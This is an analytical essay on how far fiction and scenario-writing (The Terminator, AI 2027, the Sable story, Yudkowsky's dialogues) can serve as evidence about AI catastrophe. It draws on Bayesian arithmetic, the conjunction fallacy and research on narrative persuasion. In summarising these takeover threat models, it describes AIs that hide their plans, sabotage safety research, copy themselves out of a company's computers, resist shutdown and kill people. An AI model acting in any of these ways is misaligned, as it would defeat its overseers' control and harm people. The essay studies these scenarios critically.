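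Yudkowsky once caught himself doing the same. In a discussion about whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a connection and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realized he was defending the abilities of a man who had never existed. They could properly cite only Vinge's decision to write the character that way, which might not reflect what Vinge expected to happen.

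The logical points about single paths and borrowed questions are convincing. The claim about memory is psychological, so it needs experimental evidence. Yudkowsky supports it partly with research suggesting that glimpsing a single word can shift people's probability estimates, and wonders how much more a two-hour film might shift them. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known results of that kind, so this part of the essay is weaker than it looked in 2007.

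### How far a film could move a probability

A film is also a real event, and in principle the fact that somebody made it could tell us something. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If R means that the risk is real and S that somebody writes the story, then:

odds of R after learning S = odds of R before × P(S | R) / P(S | not R)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. If writers would produce the story equally often whether or not the risk is real, the probability stays at 5 percent. If they would produce it 1.2 times as often when the risk is real, the odds become 1.2 to 19, or about 5.9 percent. The probability reaches 50 percent only if they would produce it 19 times as often.

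The fraction might be slightly above 1. The pseudonymous writer skluug argues that stories about rogue AI and serious concern about it have the same two sources: people may build machines more powerful than themselves, and those machines may not share their goals. Both claims seem plausible, so novelists use them. If they seem plausible partly because they are true, the stories are weak evidence of a real danger.

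But Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers rise up and exterminate humanity, dates from 1920, before anyone had built an electronic computer. The plot evidently appeals to audiences regardless of how AI works. Cameron couldn't have known in 1984 how the language models of 2026 would behave either, so even 1.2 seems too high.

Counting films doesn't help much, because screenwriters watch each other's films and the stories aren't independent. Ten independent stories with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would multiply the odds by about 6.2 and raise a probability of 5 percent to 25 percent. If nine of the ten merely copied the first, the whole set counts as one story and raises the probability only to 5.9 percent.

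### What a story can add

A story can sometimes change a person's mind for a good reason even though it contains no new facts about the world. Bayes' rule describes a reasoner who has already thought of every possibility and worked out what follows from each, but nobody has done this, and a story can show people something they missed.

An invented case can show that a sequence of events is coherent. skluug went back to the scripts of the *Terminator* films and found that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film it attacks because it sees all people as a threat, and in the second it is responding to an attempt to shut it down. Many people assume that a machine would attack humanity only if it hated us, and they find hatred in a machine absurd. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave this as a reason why AI risk doesn't look much like *The Terminator*, and in a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky,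 Sam Harris called spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear". A viewer who notices Skynet's motives can learn that self-protection would be reason enough to attack, which is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in a simple form.

However, audiences also follow the time-travel plot of *The Terminator* without much trouble, so finding a story coherent is a poor test of whether it could happen.

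A story can also expose a hidden assumption. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* points out that AI depends on electricity, cooling and specialized chips, and argues that in most scenarios people could stop a hostile machine by cutting these off. In the film, the attempt to do that starts the war. The plot draws attention to the assumption Wiener questioned, that people will use the switch in time, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false. The article adds that a truly intelligent machine would know that destroying the industry that sustains it would be self-defeating. That would give the machine a reason to wait until it could run the industry itself, but not to let anyone turn it off.

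A story can also give people a name for a possibility. In 2016 Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning machines that could decide to kill and act on the decision before people had agreed on any rules. The name was convenient because officials had all heard of the film and could discuss the problem without believing in Skynet.

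### Norton, Gendler and Elgin

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about thought experiments in science, which are also invented cases. Galileo, for example, used one to attack the view that heavier things fall faster. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of 8 and a small one at a speed of 4, and someone ties them together. On this view, the small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall more slowly than 8. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so it should also fall faster than 8. The view contradicts itself, so Galileo appears to have refuted it without doing an experiment.

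John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, argues in "Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?" (1996) that a thought experiment is an argument with some picturesque details added. One should be able to write it out as premises and a conclusion, and it supports the conclusion only as well as that argument does. Writing it out can reveal a weak step. For instance, the step from the contradiction in Galileo's thought experiment to the claim that all bodies fall at the same speed assumes that nothing except weight could affect the speed. That is false in air, where a feather falls more slowly than a stone.

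Tamar Gendler replied in 1998 that the argument is less convincing on its own than with the imagined stones. A stubborn follower of Aristotle could say that two tied stones are neither clearly one object nor clearly two, so his theory makes no prediction about them. This seems ridiculous when we picture the stones, because we know from a lifetime of handling things that a bit of string doesn't make that kind of difference to how they fall. Gendler argues that we may never have put this knowledge into words before imagining the case.

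Norton can answer that the knowledge is one more premise. He seems right about what justifies the conclusion, and Gendler seems right about how people come to see it. Someone who never pictured the stones might never find the missing premise, but once somebody has found it, others can check it without picturing anything.

Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, extends the idea to novels in "Fiction as Thought Experiment" (2014). She compares a fictional case to a sample, such as a paint card, which shows a colour by having it. A novel can likewise highlight a pattern that other details obscure in ordinary life, and the reader can then look for it elsewhere. *The Terminator* might serve as a sample of people handing over control that they can't take back.

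#### What each would make of ice-nine

Norton would want the disaster in *Cat's Cradle* in this form:

1. Water has a crystal form that melts at 45.8 °C and grows from a seed.
2. The world's waters are connected.
3. Nothing halts the crystal once it has started to grow.
4. So one chip in the sea would soon freeze all of it.

The novel contains no evidence for the first premise. The second is close enough to the truth. Vonnegut never states the third, so it's easy to miss while reading, but it's false because the heat released by freezing would interrupt the growth.

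Gendler's account suggests that a reader with the right experience could find that mistake by imagining the scene. Some reusable hand warmers contain a liquid solution of sodium acetate that would normally be solid at room temperature. Clicking a metal disc starts a crystal, which spreads through the pouch in seconds and makes it hot. Someone who has held one while it hardened might picture the freezing sea and wonder why it isn't getting warm. Most readers have only handled ordinary ice, which they associate with cold, so Vonnegut's mistake seems right to them when they imagine the scene. Everyone has the experience needed to judge Galileo's case, but hardly anyone has relevant experience of technologies that don't exist yet, so imagined cases about them are less trustworthy.

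Elgin could say that ice-nine is a good sample of a process whose product causes more of the same process. A chemist who remembers the novel may recognize the pattern sooner when a drug stops crystallizing in its old form. On her view, ice-nine needn't exist to be a useful sample, just as a paint card is useful even if nobody has a wall in every colour on it. But a sample can't show where else the pattern occurs. Chemists discovered at great expense that the drug ritonavir follows it, and AI systems so far follow it only in part.

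So the three would disagree about how a reader learns from *Cat's Cradle*, but none of their accounts implies that the novel is evidence that ice-nine exists.

### What the revolt plot leaves out

A film about machines needs an enemy and preferably a war. Several of the dangers that researchers discuss have neither.

In a 2019 essay, "What Failure Looks Like", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people might lose control gradually, with no single moment like 2:14 a.m. on 29 August, when Skynet becomes self-aware. Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to systems that are good at improving whatever people can measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes. The figures look fine for years while things that nobody measures get worse, and eventually too few people understand the systems well enough to change course.

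The AI Security Institute has given the British government two warnings that don't depend on a system wanting to rebel either. LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to a committee of MPs from a letter by the institute, which warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham also passed on the institute's warning that current models might build future ones without human involvement.

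People who reject the film can make the opposite mistake and overlook what it has in common with scenarios that AI researchers describe. In Christiano's second, more violent scenario, AI systems seek influence. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in an article arguing that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*, took this to mean influence over people through persuasion. As skluug points out, Christiano replied that he regarded control of the military as a central example, which makes the scenario more like the film than the article suggested.

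Skynet also acts without human accomplices, so the plot doesn't help us predict what people may do with a machine that obeys them. Kellman and Bahr describe Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. One Reddit user called it Skynet with a pleasant name. But Lavender doesn't decide to attack anyone. The important questions are how often its rankings are wrong and how carefully officers check them before a strike. The Israeli military says analysts examine each target independently. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) describes a worse case, in which American forces relied on AI to identify a target in Iran that turned out to be a primary school. The bombing killed as many as 180 people, most of them girls.

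Cameron's recent warnings are closer to these cases than to his plot. In an interview quoted in GamesRadar's *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"*, he worries that if AI is connected to weapons, possibly nuclear ones, people may have too little time to make decisions. He still calls the result a "Terminator-style apocalypse", which will make many listeners think of robots.

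An AI could cause a disaster without hating people, as in the story of the paperclip maximizer. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a sceptical columnist asked an AI system how extinction might happen and came away with the analogy of a building crew that destroys an ant hill on its site despite having nothing against ants.

### "It sounds like a film"

By the same arithmetic, the film is also weak evidence against the danger. The label "science fiction" would justify lowering an estimate of the danger from 5 percent to 1 percent only if stories about a danger were about five times as common when the danger is unreal as when it is real, and nobody has shown that they are. H. G. Wells wrote one novel about an invasion from Mars and another about atomic bombs, and a reader in 1914 couldn't have used the label to tell which of them to worry about.

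The same is true of films about objects from space hitting the Earth. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* are no more realistic than most disaster films, but that doesn't make a real impact less likely. Astronomers estimate the danger by studying craters and counting asteroids.

The complaint is fair against a detailed scenario, because every added detail is another way for a prediction to be wrong. A prediction that copied the film's whole plot would deserve a very low probability. But the implausibility of Skynet's time-travelling assassin is not evidence against simpler versions of the danger.

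Critics can also argue that films affect the people who give the warnings. Suppose experts would sound an alarm 80 percent of the time if AI were dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought there was a 5 percent chance that AI is dangerous should then raise that to about 17 percent on hearing the alarm. If growing up with science fiction doubles the experts' false alarm rate to 40 percent, the listener should raise it only to 9.5 percent. In the worst case, experts would sound the alarm equally often either way, and the listener should stay at 5 percent but not go below it.

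The same reasoning applies to commercial motives. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents the extinction story as one the AI industry itself has imposed, and the Los Angeles Times column suggests that some companies may be "doom-bragging", advertising their products by exaggerating their power. If so, a company's warning is weaker evidence, but the danger isn't any smaller. Public opinion calls for the same caution. A Politico poll cited by Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, found that about two in three Americans see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but some of them may have got the idea from *The Terminator*.

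Better objections address how the disaster would happen. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* calls an AI takeover "the stuff of science fiction", but its main argument is that machines never had to evolve and so needn't have an animal's instinct to survive and dominate. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a direct reply to that argument. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender argues that current tools share little with the thinking, feeling AIs of fiction. She may be right, but whether or not the agents in July could feel, they broke into a company's servers.

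Michael Vermeer of RAND, quoted in the Los Angeles Times column, objects that every prediction of extinction relies on critical assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and concluded that extinction through any of them would require human action and would still be hard to bring about. This case is much stronger than Huang's because a critic can examine each constraint. But nobody can be sure that untestable assumptions are false, and Vermeer's group accepted that it couldn't rule extinction out.

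Researchers can test some of the earlier steps. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Skynet has most of these abilities within moments of becoming self-aware because the plot depends on it. In real systems, researchers can measure each ability separately and track how quickly it is improving.

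## AI 2027 and the Sable story: fiction written as a forecast

Two of the best-known cautionary stories of 2025 came from people who think AI may kill everyone. AI 2027, an online scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a forecast with dates. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, devotes its middle part to a story about an AI called Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as one example of how AI might kill everyone.

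### AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Co-author Eli Lifland summarizes the rest of the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). China steals OpenBrain's model in early 2027. Over the following year, AI systems go from automating programming to outdoing the best humans at every mental task. OpenBrain finds signs that its AIs are sabotaging safety research, an employee leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee votes on whether to slow down.

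The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and the AIs design successors that are loyal to them. Governments hand them more and more control, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer method and, partly through luck, gets AIs that do what people want.

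AI 2027 describes its scenario as a best guess and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", but also says it shows only one of many possible futures. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and his co-authors credit him with "the fun parts of the story".

The title of AI 2027 misled many readers. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but each thought it would probably take longer.

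Lifland acknowledges that some of the details are improbable. The authors had to give their AIs a specific goal, for example, and he recalls giving the one they chose a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. They also couldn't just write down the most likely event at each point. If a startling event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 84 percent. A realistic scenario therefore needs some unlikely events, and critics can object to each of them.

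### Sable

Sable belongs to a fictional company called Galvanic, which runs it overnight on a huge number of chips to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. It develops plans that its makers wouldn't approve of and hides them. Later it copies itself out of the company's computers, steals money and gets people to work for it. It spreads a virus that gives people cancer, and the survivors turn over more and more computing power to AI in the hope of treatments. Once machines can run the economy, Sable no longer needs people, and it uses up the planet for its own purposes.

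Yudkowsky and Soares say that real events would unfold differently, and that they can predict only the ending. They compare this to dropping an ice cube into hot water, where nobody can predict the path of each molecule but the ice is sure to melt. Similarly, an amateur playing chess against a top program can't predict its moves but can predict the result.

In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), another podcast interview, Soares treats "how would they kill us?" as one of five questions. The others include whether AIs can become much smarter and why they would want strange things. He thinks people would die as a side effect of the AIs' other goals, as in the paperclip story. The Sable story answers only the question of how, so a reader who finds the virus far-fetched hasn't refuted him.

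### Why added detail misleads

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on how people judge the probability of combined events. In the most famous one, they described Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, but it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

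Experts made the same mistake about the future. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of the participants how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the suspension with an invasion. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, so they found it easier to believe. But it also added a second thing that had to happen:

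P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The last factor is the probability of B if A has happened. It can't exceed 1, so adding B can never make the whole more probable.

The race ending of AI 2027 needs roughly eight things to happen. AI automates programming, then goes on to surpass people at everything. Its goals conflict with ours. The company sees warning signs and continues anyway. Governments hand over control. America and China make a treaty that their AIs secretly subvert. Robots become able to sustain themselves, and the AIs then kill people. Suppose each step has an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened:

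0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

A story made entirely of likely steps has only a 17 percent chance of coming true, and adding the year 2030 or the biological weapon lowers that chance further.

A critic can abuse this arithmetic by splitting any prediction into enough steps to make it look absurd, especially by ignoring that early steps can make later ones more likely. Yudkowsky has called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". If each of the eight steps had a 95 percent chance, all eight together would have a 66 percent chance.

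Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy, which is to ask for counts instead of percentages. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 percent of people gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many men out of 100, only about 25 percent did. A reader of AI 2027 could likewise imagine 100 futures and ask how many contain a sham treaty between two AIs.

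### Many paths to the same end

The 17 percent is the probability of one story, and people could die without that story coming true. For instance, the AIs in AI 2027 don't need the treaty. Lifland says that once misaligned AIs are running everything and everyone defers to them, the outcome is "overdetermined", and that the authors chose a biological weapon only because they had to choose something. If ten mutually exclusive paths led to the same outcome, each with a 5 percent chance, that outcome would have a 50 percent chance.

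This is a good reply to anyone who attacks a single plot, but it fails if all the paths depend on the same doubtful step. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that someone builds a very powerful AI whose goals conflict with human survival. Suppose also that such an AI has ten independent ways to kill everyone, each with a 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. But the overall risk is 0.3 × 0.89, or about 27 percent, and adding more methods can't raise it above 30 percent.

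Lifland's term "overdetermined" applies only after that step. Most of the disagreement is about whether AIs will have such goals and whether people will let them run everything.

Good endings can also come about in many ways, so Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that bad endings are more likely overall, not just that there are many of them. We know that the ice cube will melt because we understand heat, and that the amateur will lose because chess programs have beaten so many people. We have no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so the book's prediction depends on its theory of what AIs will want.

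#### Five answers to "But how?"

People who doubt the danger often ask how, specifically, a catastrophe would happen. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* complains that public warnings have left readers with a general sense of alarm and nothing to act on. But answering with one detailed plot raises the conjunction problem, since each added detail makes the whole plot less likely.

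Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, answer with a set of cases instead. They classify every way AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and they write a short story for each:

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve |
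| States | Drone fleets with automatic rules for retaliation turn border clashes into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company in conflict with governments releases a deadly pathogen |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in a simulated world until they have removed its weak points |
| AI | A social media AI bribes an employee to steal a more general AI, and the two take over |

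The five categories cover every case, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did. A critic who finds the last story silly still has to answer the other four. Each story requires different precautions, since a treaty on drones, for example, wouldn't stop the terrorists.

A complete list of categories doesn't establish how probable any of them is. Each story also has many steps, and several stories share an assumption. At least three depend on robots that can keep an economy going without people, so if such robots take fifty years to arrive, all three become less urgent.

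Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a more distinct alternative in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts a sudden takeover by an advanced AI with a series of smaller, connected disruptions that gradually push society past the point of recovery. The gradual path doesn't require superintelligence, so evidence against a takeover wouldn't rule it out. The argument from many paths is stronger when the paths have different requirements, as these do.

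### Critics of AI 2027

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report that draws on The Guardian. He describes the form fairly but doesn't identify a mistake. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, makes a more useful objection in the same report. He argues that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to happen, and that real-world inertia will delay any complete change in society. Kokotajlo conceded at the time that things seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

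The most detailed criticism came from a pseudonymous writer called titotal, who examined the model behind the dates. The model used METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task an AI can complete, and in one version each doubling of the horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take:

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

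The horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whether it starts at one second or one hour. Such a curve can produce an early date almost regardless of how capable today's systems are. AI 2027 therefore needed strong evidence for the curve's shape, and titotal didn't think it had that evidence.

Lifland told AXRP that titotal made some good points and that the team adjusted its model in response. He rejected the broader charge that this kind of forecasting has little value. The team has since moved further toward titotal's view. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that forecasts from time horizons have "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so much about the shape of the curve. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

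Another critic replied with a rival forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The prediction about self-improvement can be tested, but "nothing particularly scary" is too vague to test. Even so, many people would say the break-in at Hugging Face has already proved it wrong.

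### Critics of the book

In his review of the book, Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, said the Sable plot's reliance on an invented technique felt like a contrivance. The technique makes the AI much more capable when it runs on many chips at once. This gives one system a sudden leap, whereas many people who worry about AI expect a number of competing systems to improve gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with those people on this very point.

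Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, made a related criticism of the whole argument. The authors say that people will have to get a superintelligence right on the first try, because methods that work on weaker systems may fail on one that can kill us. Collier replied that this is much more plausible if AI improves in a sudden jump, and she thought the book had not adequately defended that assumption. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from each system before they build a slightly stronger one.

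The authors can reply to Alexander that the story is only an example, and that another plot could do without the invention. That protects their conclusion, but it also means the story can't support it. Their answer to Collier is that even gradual progress must at some point cross from systems that couldn't overpower us to systems that could, and nobody can safely test what happens after that. This is a serious point, but how much it matters depends on how different the first dangerous system is from the last harmless one, and in the Sable story that difference is large by assumption.

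In the Clearer Thinking interview, host Spencer Greenberg suggested that AI models had become easier to control with each generation. Soares replied that this would happen whether the models shared our aims or had different aims that overlapped with ours during training. He thinks unusual cases are more informative, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though they can explain why they shouldn't. His reasoning is sound, but it also means that most of the behavior people see each day isn't evidence for his theory either.

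### "On Fleshling Safety"

Yudkowsky published another story in 2025, a long dialogue called "On Fleshling Safety". Two machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about whether creatures of flesh could become a danger to them. Klurl thinks they could, and Trapaucius gives one bad reason after another for not worrying. Then they reach the creatures' planet, which turns out to be present-day Earth, and things go badly for them.

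One reader accused Yudkowsky of generalization from fictional evidence, an error Yudkowsky himself had named. In the story, Klurl gives very specific examples of what they might find, and the planet then matches them. Yudkowsky had introduced the piece as nonfiction with a fictional frame, so readers would naturally take the ending as support for Klurl's reasoning and for his own. The reader compared it to a story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery, which is misleading even though people do pray and do win lotteries.

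Another reader defended the dialogue, arguing that Klurl's examples are real, since humans exist, and that Klurl says several times that he can't predict exactly what they will find. The reader also argued that a story is fair if its outcome is reasonably typical. For example, a story about someone who takes a woodworking class and then builds a table is fair because such classes often work.

The defender has the better general rule, but it doesn't justify this story. We can judge the woodworking story because we know roughly how often classes succeed, but the two machines are arguing about how often one kind of mind turns out to be dangerous to another, which nobody knows. The dialogue's arguments may still be good, but readers should judge them without regard to the machines' landing.

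### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo's team wanted people to check AI 2027 against events, but the Sable story can't be checked that way because it isn't meant to predict the events it describes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the accuracy of an earlier forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, but notes that it predicted American limits on chip exports to China for 2024, when they came in 2022, and a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

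In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published its first assessment of the scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It estimated that reality was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so a year in the story would take about 18 months. The team had predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the team had predicted. The team had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but judged the real lead to be two months at most.

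The 65 percent figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent, but nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, which the authors didn't want to dominate the result. One category was especially hard to grade. AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, so its low grade in that category partly reflects a mistake about the starting point, as one of its authors explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts.

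Later assessments were more favourable to the scenario:

| Date | The authors' estimate |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65 percent of the scenario's pace |
| July 2026 | "More like 75%" |
| August 2026 | Roughly 70 to 90 percent |
| November 2026 | AI-driven acceleration of research five months *ahead* of the scenario, if METR's estimate is right |

The August update also records an incorrect prediction. In the scenario, China begins to merge its AI companies' research in mid-2026, but the update found no sign that this had happened.

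The November figure measures something different from the others. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under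 50 percent.

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier again in April 2026. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but shifts of a year or more within a few months mean no single date deserves much confidence.

The grades also cover the easier part of the scenario. *AI 2027* says its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because until then it could mostly extend existing trends. Revenue, test scores and computing power can be expressed in numbers, but there is no such number for whether an AI has the goals its makers intended. As one reader commented under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, "aligned" is still "a claim, not a measurement". In the story, the AIs seem to behave well until they no longer need to, so good behaviour today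 would fit both endings.

Accurate early predictions should still raise our confidence in the rest, though by less than one might think. If three of the eight steps in the earlier example came true, the chance of the whole story would rise from 17 percent to 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. Getting those three right might also be a reason to trust the forecasters' judgment about the other five. But those five concern what AIs will want and what governments will let them do, and correctly predicting OpenAI's revenue is little evidence of skill at predicting either.

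## How stories affect readers, governments and AI systems

J. D. Vance, the American vice president, said in a May 2025 interview that he had read AI 2027, a scenario about the United States and China. The scenario had therefore reached a senior American official before anyone could know whether it would come true.

Even inaccurate stories can have effects. Experiments suggest that stories change readers' beliefs, usually slightly. Their influence on governments is harder to measure, because researchers can't observe what a president would have done without seeing a particular film. They can get close to that kind of comparison with AI systems by training the same model with and without the stories.

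### What readers take from a story

Psychologists call being absorbed in a story "transportation". In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Green and Brock gave students a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Some copies looked like a newspaper report and others like a piece from a fiction magazine. Afterwards the students answered questions about the real world, such as how often stabbings happen in malls and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. They also rated how absorbed they had been, including whether their minds had wandered.

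The story doesn't argue for any view on these questions, but readers who had been more absorbed gave answers that fitted it better. To compare results from different scales, psychologists often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. They call the result d, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Calculated from the averages that Green and Brock report, the differences between more and less absorbed readers were:

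| Belief that fits the story | Experiment 1 (97 people) | Experiment 2 (69 people) | Experiment 3 (274 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbings are common | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Psychiatric patients need more supervision | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| The world is unjust | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Crime doesn't pay | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

The largest experiment is the most reliable, and its effects are mostly small. With a d of 0.3, a randomly chosen reader from the more absorbed group would hold the story's view more strongly than one from the less absorbed group about 58 percent of the time.

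Green and Brock checked whether absorbed readers had already held these views. Among 50 students who had stated their beliefs five to nine weeks earlier, those beliefs didn't predict how absorbed the students became. In a fourth experiment, with 258 people, Green and Brock used reading instructions to reduce absorption, which also weakened these views. But everyone in the first experiment read about the murder, so the experiment measured the difference absorption made, not how much the story itself changed anyone's mind. Green and Appel (2024), in a review of research on transportation, write that stories change people "at least temporarily", which leaves open how long the change lasts.

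Telling students that the story was fiction made almost no difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed afterwards. *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) also found no difference in how 1,742 people read short stories labelled as based on true or fictional events. These results give some support to Yudkowsky's claim that people treat films as if the events had happened somewhere. The support is limited because the students read about a stabbing in a mall, which does happen, and readers may be more guarded about robots from the future.

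Fiction can also teach people false facts. The psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues gave students stories in which a character might mention in passing that Oslo is the capital of Finland. In a later quiz, the students repeated some of these errors, including ones that contradicted fairly well-known facts.

Marsh and Lisa Fazio tried to prevent this in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006). Warning students that the stories contained errors didn't help. Neither did using simpler stories, written for eleven- and twelve-year-olds, to leave readers more attention for checking. Students relied less on the stories only when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error, and even then they picked up some false facts.

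If this carries over to cautionary stories, their background assumptions may mislead readers more than their central inventions do. Readers of *Cat's Cradle* know that Vonnegut made up ice-nine, but they may not question the assumption that a sea could freeze without getting warmer. Similarly, someone who laughs at the time travel in *The Terminator* may still come away assuming that a dangerous AI would be a single machine with a single plan.

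### Whether science fiction changes attitudes to AI

The best test of scary film images found no clear effect from the images alone. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some participants saw a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an Avengers film. Others saw the Siri logo and an Amazon smart speaker, two friendly-looking robots, or no pictures. Participants also read a sentence about AI solving the world's problems, a sentence saying it "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

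The sentences made a small difference. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one (d = 0.17). Neither group differed significantly from people who read no sentence, whose average was 2.50. The pictures affected support only in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence appeared with the pictures of Siri and the smart speaker, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening one appeared with those of Skynet and Ultron.

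Watching a whole film might affect people more than a glance at a Terminator. It might also have no new effect, since many participants had probably known the character for decades, and an experiment can measure only the effect of one more exposure.

Stories can also make people friendlier to machines. *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* reports that videos and short written scenes reduced negative attitudes to humanlike robots (d = 0.41). But this material was made for the experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how films people choose to watch affect them. In American surveys, people who watch more science fiction tend to support AI more, perhaps because people who like technology seek the genre out.

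The evidence for broader claims about how fiction affects the mind is mixed. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading a short piece of literary fiction made people better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Three research groups repeated the experiment with 792 people and found no such benefit. OnFiction (2025) describes a preregistered experiment, one planned in advance, in which 221 people watched either science fiction or realistic television. The two kinds of programme did not differ in their effects on creativity or moral imagination. Among those who watched science fiction, the more engaged viewers scored higher on both, but this may be because imaginative people find science fiction more engaging.

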